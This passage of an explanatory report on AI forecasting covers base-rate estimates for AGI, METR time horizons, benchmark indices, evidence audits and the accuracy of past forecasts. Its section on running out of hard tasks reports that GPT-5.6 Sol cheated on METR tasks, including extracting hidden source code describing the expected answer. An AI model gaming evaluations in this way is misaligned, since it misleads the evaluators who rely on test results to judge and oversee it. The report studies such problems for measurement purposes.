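- **Other transformative technologies that people are trying to build now.** If p were much above 1/100, the same method would predict an implausible number of these within a decade.
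- **Developments that transformed work and society.** These are so rare that p should be below about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had solved them at a rate of about one in 170 a year.

Davidson thought all four arguments were fairly weak and the conjectures the least informative. The conjectures are now a good example of a reference class going out of date, because their base rate comes from a time when people did all the work, and in 2026 AI settled several famous problems within months.

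With p between 1/1000 and 1/100, the formula gives a probability of 0.9% to 5.6% by 2036. The 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, so they are a poor argument that AGI must be far away. The formula gives a very low probability only if someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take many centuries.

### Counting effort instead of years

The calculation so far gives 1957, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2026. Davidson's alternative counts each 1% increase in the total AI research done to date as a trial.

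To compare this with calendar years, Davidson assumed that p = 1/300 suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At a steady growth rate, the number of 1% steps in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so each year of AI research counts as

c = log 1.11 / log 1.043 ≈ 2.5 ordinary years

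The formula becomes cm/(b + cn + cm). It gives 8.0% for Davidson's dates, compared with 7.9% in the report, and 5.0% for the ten years to the end of 2036.

Davidson also counted increases in the computing power of the largest training run, which required a way to convert between computing and research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold (about five and a half doublings of efficiency), while total AI research had roughly doubled. Davidson therefore assumed, as a central estimate, that one doubling of research is worth five doublings of computing power. Using that ratio, I calculate 2020–2036 figures of about 7% if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and 12% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson's tables give 7.0% and 13%, and rounded inputs probably explain the difference.

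If computing power grows fourfold a year, each year counts as 6.6 ordinary years. The table applies this growth from 2020 onwards, with p = 1/300 throughout.

| What counts as a trial | Ordinary years per calendar year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1 | 2.6% |
| Research, growing 11% a year | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| Computing power, growing fourfold a year until 2036 | 6.6 | 11% |
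| Computing power, growing fourfold a year until 2030, then flat | 6.6, then 0 | 4.7% |

A base rate measured in calendar years can be badly misleading when inputs grow this fast. Ten years of fourfold growth contain as many trials as 66 years in an ordinary field, so a forecaster who counts years implicitly assumes that the extra computing power makes no difference.

Following the trend has the opposite weakness, because an input can run out. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2036, or by about a quarter each year. At that rate, spending must triple every year for computing power to grow fourfold. If a training run costs $1 billion today, one in 2036 would cost about $59 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual economic output. Cheaper chips or longer training runs could prolong the trend, but it's hard to see how it could last the whole decade.

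If growth stops in 2030, the estimate falls from 11% to 4.7%. The 4.7% figure is probably too low, since researchers could still find better ways to use the same computers, but it shows how much a high forecast can depend on continued spending.

### Combining the classes

No single reference class deserves complete trust, so it is sensible to use several and show the working. The first step is to list each class with the probability it gives, as the table above does for AGI by 2036. AI Impacts' jumps don't need a separate row, because a sudden breakthrough is one way a trial can succeed. The jumps are more useful for questions about a single trend.

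The next step is to give each class a weight. Before taking account of the failure to build AGI so far, Davidson gave 30% each to calendar years, research and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. Classes that made AGI by now more likely should lose weight, because they did worse. With p = 1/300 and fourfold growth in computing power, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 81% for calendar years, 63% for research and 56% for computing power. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance, and rescaling so that the weights add up to 100%, gives about 35%, 27% and 24%, with 14% for AGI being impossible. The weighted average is then 4.9%.

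Davidson made a similar calculation with more variants. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, falling to 4.6% assuming nobody built AGI by 2025.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for known differences between the past cases and this one. A major difference is how capable AI already is, which Davidson's method ignores. It gives the same answer whether the AI of 2026 can prove new theorems or can barely add. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose so that people could add it afterwards, which they can do with Bayes' rule. A probability of 4.9% is odds of about 1 to 19. If today's systems are four times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't, the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

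The four is only an illustration, and people will disagree about it, but the calculation shows how strong the evidence has to be to justify a confident forecast. Eli Lifland's median of 2035 implies a slightly over 50% chance of AGI by 2036. To reach that figure from 4.9%, a forecaster has to believe the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. That's a strong claim, though not an absurd one after the year AI has just had, and Lifland's critics can ask what supports it.

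Finally, the estimate should be reported as a range. With p = 1/1000 and computing growth that stops in 2030, the weighted average is about 1.5%. With p = 1/100 and growth that continues, it's about 7%. The same fourfold adjustment turns this into a range of 6% to 23%. This range shouldn't be narrowed by feel, because Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Knowing the details of a case also helps less than most people would expect. Under standard assumptions, a forecaster whose predictions correlate 0.4 with the outcomes should use a range only 8% narrower than the range for the whole class.

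### Do the weights bring the inside view back?

A critic could fairly say that this method still relies on the inside view, despite the added calculations. Forecasters who think AI is special will give most of the weight to computing power, while others will prefer calendar years, so each will get the number they started with. Davidson admits that the weights come from intuition.

I think the critic is right that judgement plays a part again, but wrong that it can then produce any answer. A weighted average has to fall within the range of the classes it combines. Before the adjustment for today's systems, no weighting of the table's rows can give more than 11%, so a forecaster who wants 50% has to cite further evidence and say how strong it is. Others can then argue about that evidence.

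Forecasters who refuse to use reference classes still face the reference class problem. Someone who estimates by intuition that AGI is 50% likely by 2036 has still decided which features of the situation matter. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability, including probability as a degree of belief, have their own forms of the problem, although philosophers usually associate it with defining probability as a frequency.

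This defence has a weakness, because the limits apply only to the classes on the list. A forecaster who dislikes the result can add another class, such as a steep trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and raise the upper limit. It's better to choose the classes before calculating the result, and to publish it both with and without any classes added later.

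## How fast are capabilities growing?

The steepest trend a forecaster could add to the list is in the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. For the best models, that time has doubled every few months since 2019, and if the trend continued for two more years, it could reach months. It therefore matters how METR measures task length and how much of the increase would carry over to ordinary work.

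### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. A task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time its own quality checks took.

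The model then attempts each task six times. Models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR picks the H and β that best fit the results. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the model's *50% time horizon*. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

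The *80% time horizon* is the length at which the same curve gives a chance of 0.8. That happens when (t/H)^β equals 1/4, so

80% horizon = H / 4^(1/β)

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. If H is ten hours and β is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success at 2.5 hours, 90% at 67 minutes and 99% at six minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

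A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's contractors, who are more like new freelancers than experienced employees because they start with little knowledge of the project.

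### From seven months to under four

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised test with 31 long tasks instead of 14. The revision cut the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks models can finish from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, but barely changed the trend since 2019. In the latest update, published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) revised METR's measurements and warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts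 the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate.

For planning, the 80% horizon is the more useful starting point. In May 2026 METR reported one of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every d months, then

horizon after m months = 3.1 hours × 2^(m/d)

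| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | 80% horizon in May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3-fold | 33 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, as revised in January 2026 | 6.9-fold | 148 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 10-fold | 315 hours |

The lowest figure is less than one 40-hour work week and the highest is nearly eight. When the doubling time is short, small changes to it also change the result a lot. A doubling time of 3.5 months, three days shorter than the latest estimate, gives about 360 hours.

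All these doubling times come from the 50% horizon. They apply to the 80% horizon only if β stays constant as models improve, because the two horizons then differ by a fixed factor of 4^(1/β). METR finds that the two trends are very similar, so a constant β is a reasonable assumption for METR's own tasks. It may not hold for work inside companies.

### Other ways to measure progress

A single benchmark covers only part of the range between weak and strong models. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) joins many of them together, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a:

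score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Adding ten to every C and every D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, and an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

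The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are of little use. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. But an improvement from four units above the difficulty to five raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A few badly written questions could hide that increase, even though the model has improved by the same amount.

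A single overall score can hide large differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). Its separate mathematics score of 170 was a record, but its software engineering score of 164 was three points below Fable 5.1's.

Epoch AI used four measures, including the ECI, to check whether progress had sped up. Several clearly accelerated around the time that the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. The measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training, so progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

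The *Remote Labor Index* tests work that is closer to ordinary employment. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The score can't keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. The best model also still falls short on more than half of the projects, which matters to a client who needs every one done properly.

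ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new by placing it in small interactive environments whose rules it has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

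Computing power is an input to AI rather than a measure of its capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Newer chips are also better at running AI agents, and Epoch estimated in November that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

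Chip supply is now growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown since 2010. If those runs kept growing fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply would rise 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years. But we couldn't use a slowdown in chip growth to predict when AI progress would slow, because algorithms could keep improving.

### The slope is more reliable than the level

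METR's human times are rough, but this matters less for the trend than one might expect. Suppose every task really takes k times as long as METR thinks. Every model's horizon is then k times as long too, and because

log(kH) = log k + log H

the whole trend line moves up by log k without getting any steeper. The doubling time stays the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread in times between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Accounting for them lengthens the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed more time. However, METR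 thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know a project.

METR's trend would understate the rate of progress if its strongest contractors did the hardest tasks. They would finish faster than typical contractors, so METR would underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore the time horizons of recent models. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

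Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the earlier rise less impressive. It matters less for current forecasts, because GPT-5 had already passed 30 minutes in 2025, and beyond that point the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line.

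### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show where its abilities ended. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from five to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who now works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks and that estimates of how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Every extrapolation in the table above lies beyond that limit, which is why the November update needed much longer tasks.

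Cheating can distort the result even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mainly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
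|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was sensible, but a result interpreted using the trend can't also count as independent evidence for it.

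Other benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release. They also cite evidence that questions from widely used tests have ended up in training data, a problem called *contamination*, which can let a model score well by remembering answers. Testers can keep questions private or replace them every month, though replacing them makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

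### An audit of the evidence

The most thorough check on all this is *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Costa collected public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 models (27 closed and 35 open-weight) and 12 benchmark versions. The forecast proved impossible without strong extra assumptions, so Costa audited the evidence instead and found three bottlenecks.

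To predict time horizons from computing power, a forecaster needs models for which both are known, and only seven of the 62 models in the sample met that condition. None of the open-weight models had a METR time horizon, though all had an estimate of training computing power. Among the closed models, 19 of 27 had no estimate of computing power, including every one released in 2026. The long trend in the computing power used for training is therefore hardest to follow at the frontier, where governments most want to know whether it has continued.

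Changes to the tests also make growth harder to measure. Seven models have scores on both the original METR test and the January revision. On average, one doubling on the old test corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that rate, a tenfold rise on the old test becomes a sixteenfold rise on the new one (10^1.206 ≈ 16). A doubling time of 165 days would also fall to 137 without any change in the models, so the new tasks could account for most of the apparent speed-up to 131 days. The new test may well be better, but seven models are too few to settle the size of the effect. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

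In March, METR (2026) also reported that correcting a statistical mistake in its calculations had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. A 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress at the latest rate, but METR had published the 131-day figure before making the correction.

The last bottleneck is dependence on one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa squares each source's share of the results and adds the squares, which gives 0.542. With n equal sources the sum would be 1/n, so the results are as concentrated as if they came from about 1.85 equal sources (1/0.542). Costa chose the models partly to compare METR's horizons with computing power, which explains some of the concentration. Even so, the 52 results share tasks and methods, so they can also share errors.

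Costa still thinks forecasting is worthwhile, and wants forecasters to specify the test version, the software around the model and the computing budget. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates why. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on it differ by nearly 30 points, even though the model was the same.

### Evidence that only companies have

METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's older tests were nearly exhausted, so it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one demanding task about speeding up the training of a small language model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR made its observations on 23 September 2026, but the public couldn't read them until 9 November.

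For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR much more of its internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That would be a major change in the trend, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it.

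### What the trend can support

AI capabilities are rising, and this is about as well established as anything in AI forecasting. Time horizons, the ECI, freelance projects and unfamiliar puzzles all show improvement, and the flaws in these measures are different enough that a shared error is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Sarma and colleagues put the most trust in the drivers of AI progress. They think trends in computing power are useful for prediction because they follow from the economics of hardware, and trends in investment are useful because investors risk their own money. They also consider *scaling laws*, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, useful for prediction. They have less confidence in individual benchmarks, which degrade quickly, and even less in predicted dates for AGI. They advise governments to use these dates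 to construct scenarios rather than to plan around a single year.

The rate of progress is much less certain. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 33 hours in May 2028; if it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 315. If the starting point is also wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the range widens to about 15 to 725 hours. The recent 3.6-month rate deserves more weight for the next year, because it held when METR moved to longer tasks. The case for it is weaker over two years, because growth would have to continue at that rate while the supply of chips expands more slowly than before.

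The trend is a poor guide to which jobs AI will do reliably. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models most easily on these tasks. The November update therefore added some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations they designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

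Tests on everyday office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the ECI. None of them, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026) makes the sharpest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes. It also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

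Naam had to convert ECI scores into time horizons to make this comparison, and the conversion adds some error. A bigger problem is that researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could do as described, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. The 12 minutes may therefore partly reflect the tasks rather than the models.

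OpenAI's results look better at a lower standard of reliability. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So performance at around 50% success can improve quickly while performance at 80% lags behind, even though METR found similar trends for both on its own tasks. An employer who can check the results and discard the failures may already save a lot of time with such an agent, but one who needs to leave it unsupervised can't assume it will be reliable enough by the same date.

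Results also vary widely between technical jobs at the same AI company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves its models to users. A single time horizon would not have predicted this gap.

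## How accurate have forecasts been?

Many AI forecasts for 2023 to 2026 can now be checked. In most of the large misses on capabilities, AI improved faster than forecasters expected. On AI's effects on business and public opinion, forecasters overestimated some effects and underestimated others.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts, made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

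Four of these were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
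| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier scores for the Olympiad question are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

How much worse these results look together depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts', which would be overwhelming evidence of bias. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they were as closely connected as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest individual probability, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters (about one in 43) and 8.6% for the experts (about one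 in 12). The truth is somewhere in between, and the four outcomes should probably be treated more like one surprise than four independent ones.

Forecasters had also underestimated progress in earlier contests. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional superforecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests in the table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they badly underestimated progress, and that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did in Steinhardt's results, but the superforecasters were further off in the tournament, so a government can't fix the problem just by consulting one group instead of the other.

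The tournament's participants were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Their better AI scores may partly reflect a habit of optimism about their own subjects.

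Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, though "nothing will change" would have missed all four AI results.

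The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is a good argument for starting with the trend and asking a panel for reasons to depart from it.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run views deserve trust. But it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100.

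### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately in 2025. At the start of the year, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting figures below include the scores of OpenAI's o3 model where available.

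| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
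| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. Some forecasters had expected SWE-bench to be nearly saturated by December, arguing that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. The least accurate benchmark forecast was on hacking, the skill that matters most to the hospital. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might attract scrutiny.

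Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Despite this, the group did not overestimate progress on most of the benchmarks. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Short-term accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whose date for AGI to believe, which fits the tournament's finding about long-run views.

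The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasting accuracy, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes. However, Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

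The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

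### Overtaken within weeks

The LEAP panel began in June 2025, so few of its questions have formally resolved. Events have overtaken some of its forecasts anyway.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had solved three different problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of two or three problems is a weak basis for saying by how much.

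Experts also underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that the median expert expected by December.

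The experts' forecast was in line with the longer-term trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's estimate for 2019 to early 2025. The forecast was too low because the recent trend was faster and the starting point was about to go out of date. GPT-6 Astra has probably passed 3.4 hours since then. Its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, so an 80% horizon below 3.4 hours would be less than about a twelfth of its 50% horizon.

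Their longer-range forecast was more conservative. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and it would reach eight hours by about February 2027 even at the old doubling time of seven months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have to start almost immediately for their median forecast to be right.

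### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest open problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's experts at the time gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

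AI helped solve two of them in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function and, through them, how prime numbers are distributed.

The experts' early figures are close to what a simple base rate would have given. If people solve one such problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution in the next t years is

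1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. For the first two dates, the median expert's answer was about what one would expect if AI didn't speed up mathematics but got some credit for whatever mathematicians solved.

Some panelists who gave low probabilities argued from the number of problems solved since 2000. Others thought that language models could only recombine known techniques, and that a Millennium problem would need a new kind of AI. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. More optimistic panelists pointed out that computers can check proofs. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem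 and might do so within 18 months. A different company produced the solution about two months after that period ended, but people who took Hassabis seriously were much closer to the truth than those who dismissed his claim as marketing.

Counting solved problems also ignores progress on unsolved ones. Quanta Magazine traces the change in mathematicians' expectations about Navier–Stokes to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found evidence that the related Euler equations can blow up. A specialist who knew this work had a reason, which most of the panel lacked, to depart from the base rate.

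The 10% forecast may still get an excellent score because LEAP's question resolves on reports from the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to put only 2% on 2027, although he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the panel's 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01. If we score it on whether AI had helped to solve a problem by then, it gets 0.81.

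Some of the panel's caution was therefore about procedure, though it's impossible to tell how much. Procedure can't explain all of it, since a quarter of experts gave a probability of 30% or less even for 2040, when a two-year wait hardly matters. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) were also cautious. Their median was December 2035, though the question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

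These two results are also connected. In an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says a "step change" in an internal model's performance led it to try the model on every open Millennium problem at once. The agents settled Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after starting. When one improvement is applied to every problem on a list, several can be solved at around the same time. A forecaster who treats each solution as unlikely and independent of the others will therefore underestimate the chance of several in one year.

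### How forecasters changed their dates

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance today but expects to say either 20% or 40% next year, with equal probability. Their forecast today should be 30%, the average of the two. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly.

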